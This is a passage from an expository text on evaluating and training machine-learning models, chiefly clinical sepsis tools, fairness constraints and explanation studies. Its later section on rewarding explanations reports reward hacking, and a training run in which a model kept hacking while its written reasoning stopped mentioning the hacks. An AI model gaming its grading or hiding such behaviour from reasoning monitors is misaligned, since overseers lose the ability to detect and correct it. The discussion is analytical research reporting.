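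Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by testing the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran silently. It scored 0.86. On this measure, the second version seems to generalize to other hospitals much better than the first.

But the result depends heavily on what the testers count. The 0.86 comes from one score per hospital stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. Ward staff see a stream of scores and must decide each time whether to act. When Tuttle and colleagues checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the score fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one instead of six. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions,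 over 12 hours, and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85. The tuning and the different methods may explain the smaller drop.

The choice of patients matters too. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. They set the alert threshold there to catch 60 percent of the remaining cases, or about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

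Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the score fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The pause in the invented night ward may do less harm because it lasts only an hour and ends if a patient's readings get worse. The hospital should still test the tool with the pause switched on.

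### Fairness and missed cases

A developer who suspects that a model fails one group more often can compare false-negative rates, the share of real cases that the model misses in each group:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{\text{missed cases in group A}}{\text{all cases in group A}} - \frac{\text{missed cases in group B}}{\text{all cases in group B}}\right|$$

Tuttle and colleagues report how many sepsis cases the Epic model caught in each age group, from which the gap can be worked out:

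| Age | Sepsis cases | Missed | Share missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35 | 65% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 183 | 41% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 181 | 33% | 0.75 |

The model misses almost two-thirds of cases among the youngest patients and a third among the oldest, a gap of 32 percentage points. Its ranking score is highest for the youngest, but few of them reach the alert threshold, which is the same for everyone. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more cases but also raise more false alerts. The fairness audit by Wong and colleagues compared ranking scores between groups and found nothing notable, but ranking scores can hide this kind of gap.

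The model missed 40 percent of cases among Black patients and 37 percent among white patients. Tuttle and colleagues call its performance similar across racial groups, but only 77 of the cases were in Black patients, so the true miss rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 15 points higher to 8 points lower than for white patients. A hospital would need far more data to rule out a gap of more than five points.

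A target for the gap should also limit the share of patients missed in each group. Otherwise developers could meet the target by catching fewer of the older patients.

### Certainty and calibration error

A clinician who asks how sure the model is may need its probabilities to match what happens. To measure this, a developer sorts predictions into bands and compares the average predicted risk in each band with the share of patients who had the event:

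$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average predicted risk}_b - \text{observed rate}_b\big|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of patients in band *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model predicts a 5 percent risk for 800 patients, and 40 of them (5 percent) deteriorate. It predicts a 40 percent risk for another 200 patients, but only 50 of them (25 percent) deteriorate. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. All of that error comes from the 15-point gap in the high-risk band. Doctors worry about these patients most, so the target might set a separate limit for them.

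A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 9 percent would have a calibration error of zero, because 90 of them deteriorate, but it would be useless for deciding whom to check first. A calibration target therefore only makes sense alongside a target for how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't.

Some models don't produce probabilities. The Epic model gives a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 30 does not mean a 30 percent risk. Staff may well read it that way, so a hospital should either convert the scores to probabilities or tell staff that they aren't probabilities. Developers often don't check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that studies in that field still do too little to assess calibration and performance in new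 places.

### Causal validity and trials

If people will use predictions to choose a treatment, the developers need to compare the model's predicted effect with evidence about the real one:

$$\text{causal error} = \big|\text{effect the model predicts} - \text{effect in a trial}\big|$$

Suppose a model predicts that a drug would reduce the death rate among a certain kind of patient from 20 to 12 percent, an effect of eight percentage points. In a randomised trial on similar patients, 200 of 1,000 die without the drug and 170 of 1,000 die with it. The measured effect is three points, so the model's causal error is five points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between zero and about six points, so the model's prediction is probably too optimistic.

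Often there is no trial, and running one on pneumonia patients with asthma would be unethical. The developers can then write down their best estimate and its assumptions. In the earlier invented example, the estimate was that 30 percent of asthma patients would die without intensive care, assuming that the few who went without it were otherwise like the rest. A model that predicted a 7.5 percent risk for them would be 22.5 points below that estimate. The estimate may be wrong, but a doctor can see the assumption and dispute it.

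Comparing a model with a trial also tests it only on the patients who took part. The model could match the average effect exactly while overstating the benefit for older patients and understating it for younger ones.

### Equal scores, different models

A model with an excellent test score may not do well on these measures. In 2020, researchers at Google led by Alexander D'Amour described why, and called the problem *underspecification*. Training usually begins from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained several versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, changing only the random starting numbers. The versions did about equally well on the usual test, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing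 from the training data.

The ordinary score gives a developer no reason to prefer one of these versions, so the choice is arbitrary unless another test distinguishes them. The four measures are therefore useful even to a team that can't change its training method, because it could train ten versions and keep the one that does best on the missing objective.

The team should then test that version again on fresh data. If ten versions each truly caught 80 percent of deteriorating patients and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would typically seem to catch almost 90 percent of a sample of 40. Real versions share many mistakes, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

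### Criteria written by physicians

Open questions often have no single correct answer to compare with a language model's reply. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses written criteria instead. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the reply tells someone with certain symptoms to seek emergency care. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and another language model marks the replies. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at the time, 60 percent, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

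Written criteria are a practical way to record objectives that nobody could express as a single formula, and developers can also use them as rewards in training. But physicians who write the criteria may leave out things that patients would want to know. A parent who reads that a child's fever is probably harmless might ask, "How do you know it isn't meningitis?" A criterion about listing warning signs would cover part of this question, but perhaps not the parent's wish to know how certain the answer is.

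Experts' lists have been incomplete before, as researchers found when they compared IBM's question bank with what users asked. To test a set of health criteria, researchers could show replies to patients, collect their remaining questions and count how many relate to an existing criterion. If the criteria cover 130 of 200 questions, the other 70 could suggest new criteria. Physicians would still need to review the criteria, because patients may not know to ask about a dangerous drug interaction.

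### Whether an explanation helps people decide

If people do need an explanation, for example to notice when the model is wrong, the explanation needs a test too. The basic experiment is to show some people the model's prediction alone and others the same prediction with an explanation, then compare their decisions. Some of the predictions must be wrong, because an explanation that makes people always agree with the model will look helpful whenever the model is right.

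Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure two things separately. *Agreement* is how often people accept the model's answer when it is correct, and *error recovery* is how often they find the correct answer when the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, then

$$\text{people's accuracy} = a \times \text{agreement} + (1-a) \times \text{error recovery}$$

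In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with a model that was right 60 percent of the time. Written explanations from a language model raised agreement from 62.5 to 89.2 percent and error recovery from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. People's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, above the model's own 60 percent.

On visual puzzles, the explanations did not help. People who saw explanations had 84.2 percent agreement and 16.2 percent recovery, while people who saw the model's probabilities had 75.8 and 37.5 percent. With a model that is right 60 percent of the time, people who see the probabilities are more accurate, at 60.5 percent against 57. If agreement and recovery stayed the same with a model that was right 95 percent of the time, people who saw explanations would be more accurate, at 81 percent against 74. These differences were not statistically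 significant, but the arithmetic is a good reason to report both rates. Explanations may have worked better for the logic questions because a reader can check a written argument line by line.

The best-known medical experiment, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays, and for the biased models they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

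Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heat maps lowered it by 9.1. The difference could easily be chance. The results are consistent with anything from the heat maps undoing about two-thirds of the loss to making it slightly worse. A developer who looked through hundreds of these maps might well have noticed the bones, so an explanation that doesn't help clinicians with individual patients could still be useful in an audit.

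Later experiments have also had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases rather than 75. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

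The paper concludes that the reasoning helps doctors correct errors. Its own figures make this doubtful, since radiologists in both groups followed about 30 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did worse, accepting the model's first choice in 80 percent of such cases.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict people's incomes or students' results. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not noticeably improve their accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and only to 88.5 percent when explanations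 were added. But *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they had explanations.

Asking people what they think of explanations cannot replace these experiments. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) found in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* that three kinds of explanation increased the trust of 39 nurses and physicians in a model, and they recommend providing explanations. But every case in the study was a high-risk patient whom the model had correctly flagged, so the study could not test whether explanations led clinicians to trust the model when it was wrong.

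*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested ten clinicians on a model's predictions, half of which were wrong. The clinicians agreed with the model in 86 percent of cases on average, so even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the hospital may sometimes have been mistaken. All the clinicians saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether they would have been more careful without them.

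Comparing real explanations with scrambled ones can also show whether their content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which doctors saw a model's insulin doses alongside explanations. The researchers randomly scrambled some of the explanations, without telling the doctors, to compare the effects of real and faulty ones. If scrambled explanations change decisions as much as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

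### Whether the request goes away

A model can meet its target even if the developers misunderstood the request. To check for this, we propose showing the results to the people who made the request and seeing whether they keep asking.

Suppose nurses on the night ward asked for an explanation of 60 of the 400 alerts in the original four weeks, or 15 percent. The new version raises 146 alerts. If nurses ask about 22 of them, requests have fallen by almost two-thirds, but the rate is still 15 percent. The tool interrupts nurses less often, but they find its alerts as puzzling as before. If they ask about only six, the rate has fallen to 4 percent, and the diagnosis was probably right.

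The hospital could combine this check with the experiment suggested earlier by giving every ward the new version but showing its test results to only some of them. If requests for explanation fall equally in all wards, the better alerts probably caused the drop.

The wording of any remaining requests also matters. "Why does it keep doing this?" would mean that the nurses still get repeated alerts or don't believe the results. "Does it work for patients on dialysis?" would be a new question, which the team could take through the diagnostic table.

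People may also stop asking because they have stopped thinking about the alerts. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician in HIV care described looking for an explanation only when the model's risk rating differed from their own. If the two matched, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click". A clinician who adopts the model's view will never notice a mismatch. The hospital should therefore have nurses record their own judgement of some patients before they see the score, and check how often they overrule alerts that turn out to be false. If requests and overrides both fall while the share of false alerts stays the same, the nurses may be trusting the tool too much.

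## How to train a model on the missing objective

Once developers can measure a missing objective, they can use the measurement as a test to pick the best of the models that ordinary training produces. Or they can turn it into a *training target*, meaning a label, constraint, penalty or reward that changes what the model learns.

A test can only select from the models that training produces. If all ten versions of a sepsis model miss more than half of the young patients, choosing the best one will not help those patients much. Training on the property may produce a model that ordinary training would never have reached, but the model will also learn from any flaw in the measurement. On the invented night ward, the log counts an alert as false if a nurse responded and prevented the deterioration. In a test, this flaw makes a good tool look slightly worse. A new tool trained to avoid alerts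 logged as false may learn not to alert nurses to the patients they are best at saving.

A measurement is also weaker evidence once developers have trained on it, just as an exam is a worse test of students who saw the questions beforehand. A team that trains on a property therefore needs another way to check it, such as testing the model on data from a hospital that took no part in training.

### Changing the label or the data

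The most direct option is to change the label and leave the rest of the training alone, as researchers did when they retrained the care-management score on illness instead of cost. For the doctor who complained about getting calls after already ordering blood cultures, the developers of Sepsis Watch could try counting an hour as positive only if sepsis followed and nobody had yet ordered a test for infection. Training would then no longer reward the model for detecting that a doctor was already worried. But the model would also give low scores to patients with sepsis whose doctors had ordered tests, and a nurse might take a low score to mean that a patient was safe.

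Relabelling works only if the records contain something better to predict. The pneumonia records could not show who would have died without intensive care, so no choice of label would have helped.

If the labels are right but some kinds of cases are rare, developers can change the mix of cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of the pictures correctly from the background. Researchers call this a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

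One remedy is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 pictures in the Waterbirds training set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that a model trained on such a balanced sample correctly classified 89.1 percent of the pictures in its worst group, compared with 85.5 percent for a model trained on the full set. More data in the original proportions would mostly have added pictures to the groups that were already large.

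### Constraining the model

Sometimes developers know which way a prediction should move when an input changes. A *monotonicity constraint* stops a model from lowering its prediction when a chosen input goes up and the other inputs stay the same. For example, a lender could require that a longer record of on-time payments never lowers an applicant's score. In models built from decision trees, the training algorithm rejects any branch that would break the rule. Software such as XGBoost offers the constraint as a setting.

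A constraint of this kind suits the Toronto clinicians who wanted a model's variables to fit medical evidence, but it fixes only the direction of an effect. In the pneumonia model, it would stop the asthma term at zero, which has the same limits as editing the term by hand. Some inputs, such as heart rate, also have no single direction to enforce because both extremes are dangerous.

Developers can also constrain a measured quantity, such as the gap in error rates between two groups of loan applicants:

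$$\min_f \ \text{loss}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(f) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the largest gap the lender will accept. The alternative is to add the gap to the loss as a penalty, multiplied by a weight *λ*:

$$\min_f \ \text{loss}(f) + \lambda \times \text{gap}(f)$$

Suppose model A has an error rate of 8 percent and a gap of 12 percentage points, while model B has an error rate of 9 percent and a gap of 3 points. If the lender limits the gap to 5 points, only B qualifies. If the lender instead uses a penalty with weight *λ*, A's total is 0.08 + 0.12*λ* and B's is 0.09 + 0.03*λ*. B's total is lower when 0.09*λ* exceeds 0.01, so *λ* must be above about 0.11.

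The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose there is also a model C, with an error rate of 8.7 percent and a gap of 8 points. A lender that limits the gap to 8 points would choose C, because it is more accurate than B. But no penalty weight would select C, because its total is lower than A's only if the weight is above 0.175, and lower than B's only if the weight is below 0.06.

Training algorithms often approximate a constraint by raising the penalty weight whenever the gap is too large, which can make them alternate between models like A and B. A lender with a firm limit may do better to train many versions and keep the most accurate one that meets the limit. With either method, a gap that is small on past applicants may be larger on new ones, so the lender still has to test for it.

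### Who should choose the weight

Accuracy cannot settle the weight, because the lowest error rate always comes from a weight of zero. The choice depends on how many extra mistakes a smaller gap is worth, and on who will bear them. Suppose the lender has the same 20,000 applicants as before, and both models make more mistakes about the minority:

| Mistakes about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
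| 15,000 majority applicants | 750 | about 1,240 |
| 5,000 minority applicants | 850 | about 560 |
| Everyone | 1,600 | 1,800 |

Model B narrows the gap partly by treating minority applicants better and partly by treating majority applicants worse. Someone who cares about fairness might reasonably object to the second part. The lender could then add a limit on the majority's error rate or pay for better data on the minority.

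Few people could say whether 0.11 is the right weight, but many could form an opinion from this table. It would therefore be sensible for developers to train models at several weights and show the results to the people affected, or to a consumer group or regulator acting for them. They would also need to know which mistakes are wrongful refusals and which are loans that borrowers can't repay, since an error rate counts both equally. The lender's managers may still make the final decision, but they should record it as their own instead of leaving it in a configuration file.

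### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group fares worst:

$$\min_f \ \max_g \ \big(\text{average loss of } f \text{ in group } g\big)$$

During training, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. This addresses the omission of both fairness between groups and robustness to changes in the mix of groups, such as when a hospital starts to admit more young patients. The method doesn't require choosing a penalty weight, but its tradeoff is extreme, since harm to the other groups doesn't count as long as they stay better off than the worst one.

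When Sagawa and colleagues first tried this on large neural networks, it did little on two of their three tasks. In one of these tasks, the model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were rare. The model was right about only 41.1 percent of its worst group with either kind of training. The networks had memorised the training examples, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the new objective had nothing left to improve. It worked once the researchers prevented memorisation, for example by stopping training early:

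| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO with early stopping: average | Group DRO with early stopping: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for a loss of one to four points in average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues later found that much of the benefit comes from how developers choose the final model. They tried many settings for each training method on four datasets, including these three, then picked the best version either by its average accuracy or by its accuracy in the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets:

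| Training method | Version chosen by average accuracy | Version chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Using the groups only for testing, to choose between ordinary models, added almost 16 points, whereas using them only for training, in group DRO, added about 8. Doing both was best. A team that can label only a few hundred cases by group should therefore probably use those labels for testing first. Group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points on the sentence task, but on the other tasks, cutting the groups to equal size worked about as well and was around seven times faster.

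The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group's labels are unreliable, a model trained with group DRO may fit the errors in them. This is a danger in medicine, because the patients who fare worst often have the poorest records.

Developers may also choose the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had these in different proportions. When researchers balanced the test images by drains and wires, the model did equally well for both sexes.

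Alloula and colleagues imitated this case with artificial versions of four datasets. A misleading feature matched the correct answer 95 percent of the time in one subgroup and 80 percent in the other, so a model that relied only on this feature would be 15 percentage points more accurate for the first subgroup. The subgroups were already the same size, so balancing their sizes would change nothing. The researchers tested four correction methods with up to 15 ways of dividing the data, and some divisions gave worse results than no correction. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not a good enough reason to train on those groups. The gap shows that something is wrong, but developers still have to find the cause.

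### Training across environments

Other methods use the fact that spurious correlations often differ from place to place. Suppose that 90 percent of X-rays marked "portable" show disease at one hospital, but only 60 percent do at another. A certain shadow on the lung means disease in 80 percent of cases at both. A model would need to weight the mark differently at each hospital, but could weight the shadow the same at both. *Invariant risk minimization* changes the training objective so that the model favours features like the shadow, whose relationship to the answer is the same in every environment.

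This addresses robustness to new sites, and it could help with causal validity if causes are more stable than coincidences. But the coincidences have to vary between environments. If every hospital sends asthma patients straight to intensive care, asthma will predict survival at all of them, and the method will keep this dangerous pattern because it is consistent.

Later results have been disappointing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reviews this research and notes that independent comparisons of robust training methods have had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well or better. A hospital group with data from several sites could still try the method, but should test it against ordinary training on data from a site left out of training.

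### Penalising reliance on the wrong features

Developers who know which feature is misleading can penalise the model for using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the loss for this purpose. Someone first marks the parts of each input that should not matter. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the model's weights small, the loss is then

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \sum_{\text{marked inputs}} \big(\text{sensitivity of the prediction to that input}\big)^2$$

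The sensitivity is a gradient, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities would change if the input changed very slightly.

In one experiment, the researchers added a small grey patch to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. Training on these pictures lowered a network's test accuracy from its normal 96 percent to 55 percent. When the researchers marked the patches and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to normal.

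They usually set the weight to 1,000. This number can't be compared with the 0.11 in the lending example because the two terms of this loss are in different units. Developers often choose such weights by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that check would fail here if the held-out pictures had the same patches as the training pictures. Ross and colleagues recommend raising the weight until the two terms are about the same size. If the weight is much too high, the model does no better than guessing.

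Developers may not need to mark many inputs. In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, 50 marked examples were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, provided that every training step included some of them. But the method works only for features that someone can point to. A developer could mark the word "portable" on an X-ray, but probably not a slight difference in contrast between two scanners. For asthma, the penalty could at most stop the model from using the feature, which has the same limits as deleting it.

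If nobody knows which feature is misleading, the researchers suggest training several models in turn and penalising each for relying on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then use explanations of which features each model relies on to choose between them, which is more realistic than asking a busy clinician to check every prediction. On the digits with grey patches, the second model was already as accurate as one trained without patches.

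Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and some later relatives of this penalty on images with strong spurious correlations. In most of their datasets, the rarest groups had only eight training images each. Averaged over the nine versions of the datasets they used, their results were:

| Method | Accuracy, averaged across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65% | 22% |
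| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| Penalty on sensitivity to the misleading feature | 79% | 61% |
| Extra training images altered to expose the error | 84% | 63% |

In this test the penalty applies to a pattern in the network's internal calculations that corresponds to the misleading feature, so nobody has to mark individual pixels. The penalty beat group DRO overall, but on one set of tissue images for detecting cancer, it left average accuracy across groups at about 75 percent, while group DRO raised it to 81 percent.

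The comparison may be a little unfair to group DRO, because the researchers applied it to models that had already learned the wrong pattern instead of using it from the start. The method in the last row also relied on a second model, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. Bender co-invented that method.

Group DRO and the penalty both required labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. An automated tool that groups images by which parts influenced the model produced no usable labels in four of the nine versions. The validation data also had only two images from each of the rarest groups, far too few to choose settings reliably. A hospital that suspects a problem with a rare kind of patient would face the same difficulty.

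### Human judgments and written criteria as rewards

Language models produce answers that no single label can capture, so developers often train them on people's judgments. In the most common approach, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts which one they will prefer:

$$P(\text{prefer answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

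This formula is the choice model from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, with only two options. If the first answer scores one point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The developers then use the score as a reward when they train the language model.

A preference combines everything a person liked or disliked about an answer. A parent may choose the more reassuring of two answers about a child's fever, even if the other is safer. Written criteria separate qualities such as reassurance and safety. Developers can use criteria like those in HealthBench to reward a language model during training as well as to test it. The model writes several answers, another model checks each against the criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

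Suppose physicians grade answers to the question about fever. They give 5 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for saying what nobody can know without examining the child, and 2 for asking the child's age. They subtract 6 points for recommending an unsafe dose of medicine. One answer lists the symptoms and asks the age, so it earns 7 of 10 points. Another does all three but recommends an unsafe dose, so it earns 4. If the physicians had subtracted only 2 points for the dose, the dangerous answer would have scored higher, 8 to 7. The points act as penalty weights, and someone should check them against examples like this one before training starts.

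Criteria of this kind partly answer Lipton's question about how anyone could write a function for ethics. Experts can write thousands of small judgments about particular cases instead of one complete function. But training doesn't reward a model for anything the criteria leave out. The model may also learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without serving their purpose. For example, it could add every known warning sign to every answer, which would earn points but frighten parents. Reinforcement learning tends to make models better at finding such loopholes, so developers need new criteria, preferably from different physicians, to judge the result.

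### Rewarding the explanation instead of the property

Rewarding a model for giving good explanations when people ask for them may not improve its decisions. For example, a lender might have reviewers rate how fair a model's stated reasons sound, then train the model on those ratings. The ratings could rise while the decisions stay the same, because it may be easier to learn what reviewers like to read than to treat applicants more fairly.

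A language model's written reasons can misstate how it reached its answer, even if nobody trained the model to make them sound good. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes models that answered yes both to whether X is bigger than Y and to whether Y is bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time. Commercial models did this at rates of up to 13 percent. The rate was much lower in models trained to reason at length, at 0.04 percent for the best one. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a low rate on simple comparisons does not guarantee honest reasons when training rewards something other than honesty.

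Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect on *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent during training, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

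The 61 percent drop would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The hacks that the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The reasoning would therefore have left out a much larger share of the hacks, even as the total grew.

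In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs. Cheng also says Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models, so the effect may be smaller in other models.

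The same problem could arise with any explanation that developers reward. The lender should train on the decisions themselves, for example by penalising the gap in error rates, and leave the stated reasons out of the reward. An auditor who reads those reasons later can learn something from them, because training put less pressure on the model to make them look good.

The penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* also acts on a kind of explanation, the model's gradients, which may seem to break this rule. But developers calculate gradients from the model itself, so they can't differ from its behaviour as easily as a verbal explanation can. Even so, gradients only describe the effect of very small changes, and a model could become insensitive to slight changes in the grey patch while still responding to large ones. To show that the penalty had worked, the researchers randomised the patches and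 counted how many digits the network got right, rather than relying on the gradients.

### Explanations as a source of fixes

Developers may still have reason to look inside models. Orgad and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can reveal a failure but not its origin or a principled way to fix it. They want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it changes the decisions people make.

Some of the examples Orgad and colleagues give involve changing the training data. One technique estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and researchers have used it to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. A robotics project used a similar method to identify demonstrations that made a robot worse, then achieved the best results in its field with only 33 percent of the original data. Other researchers have corrected a behaviour by changing particular parts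 of a model instead of retraining all of it. This would be useful to a hospital that could not afford to retrain a model after every complaint, though Orgad and colleagues say that such repairs are not yet fully practical.

Orgad and colleagues also concede that when researchers compared ways of steering language models, simpler methods often worked better than intervening on the model's internal workings. These methods were rewriting the instructions and giving the model a little extra training. Orgad and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare each new repair with these alternatives and check that it does not damage anything else.

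Interpretability probably helps more when developers know that something is wrong but not what to train on. In the chest X-ray case, a test had already revealed the gap between men and women, and balancing the data by sex had failed. Somebody had to discover that the model was relying on drains and wires before developers could label the images that contained them and try the easiest remedy first, balancing the training data for them.
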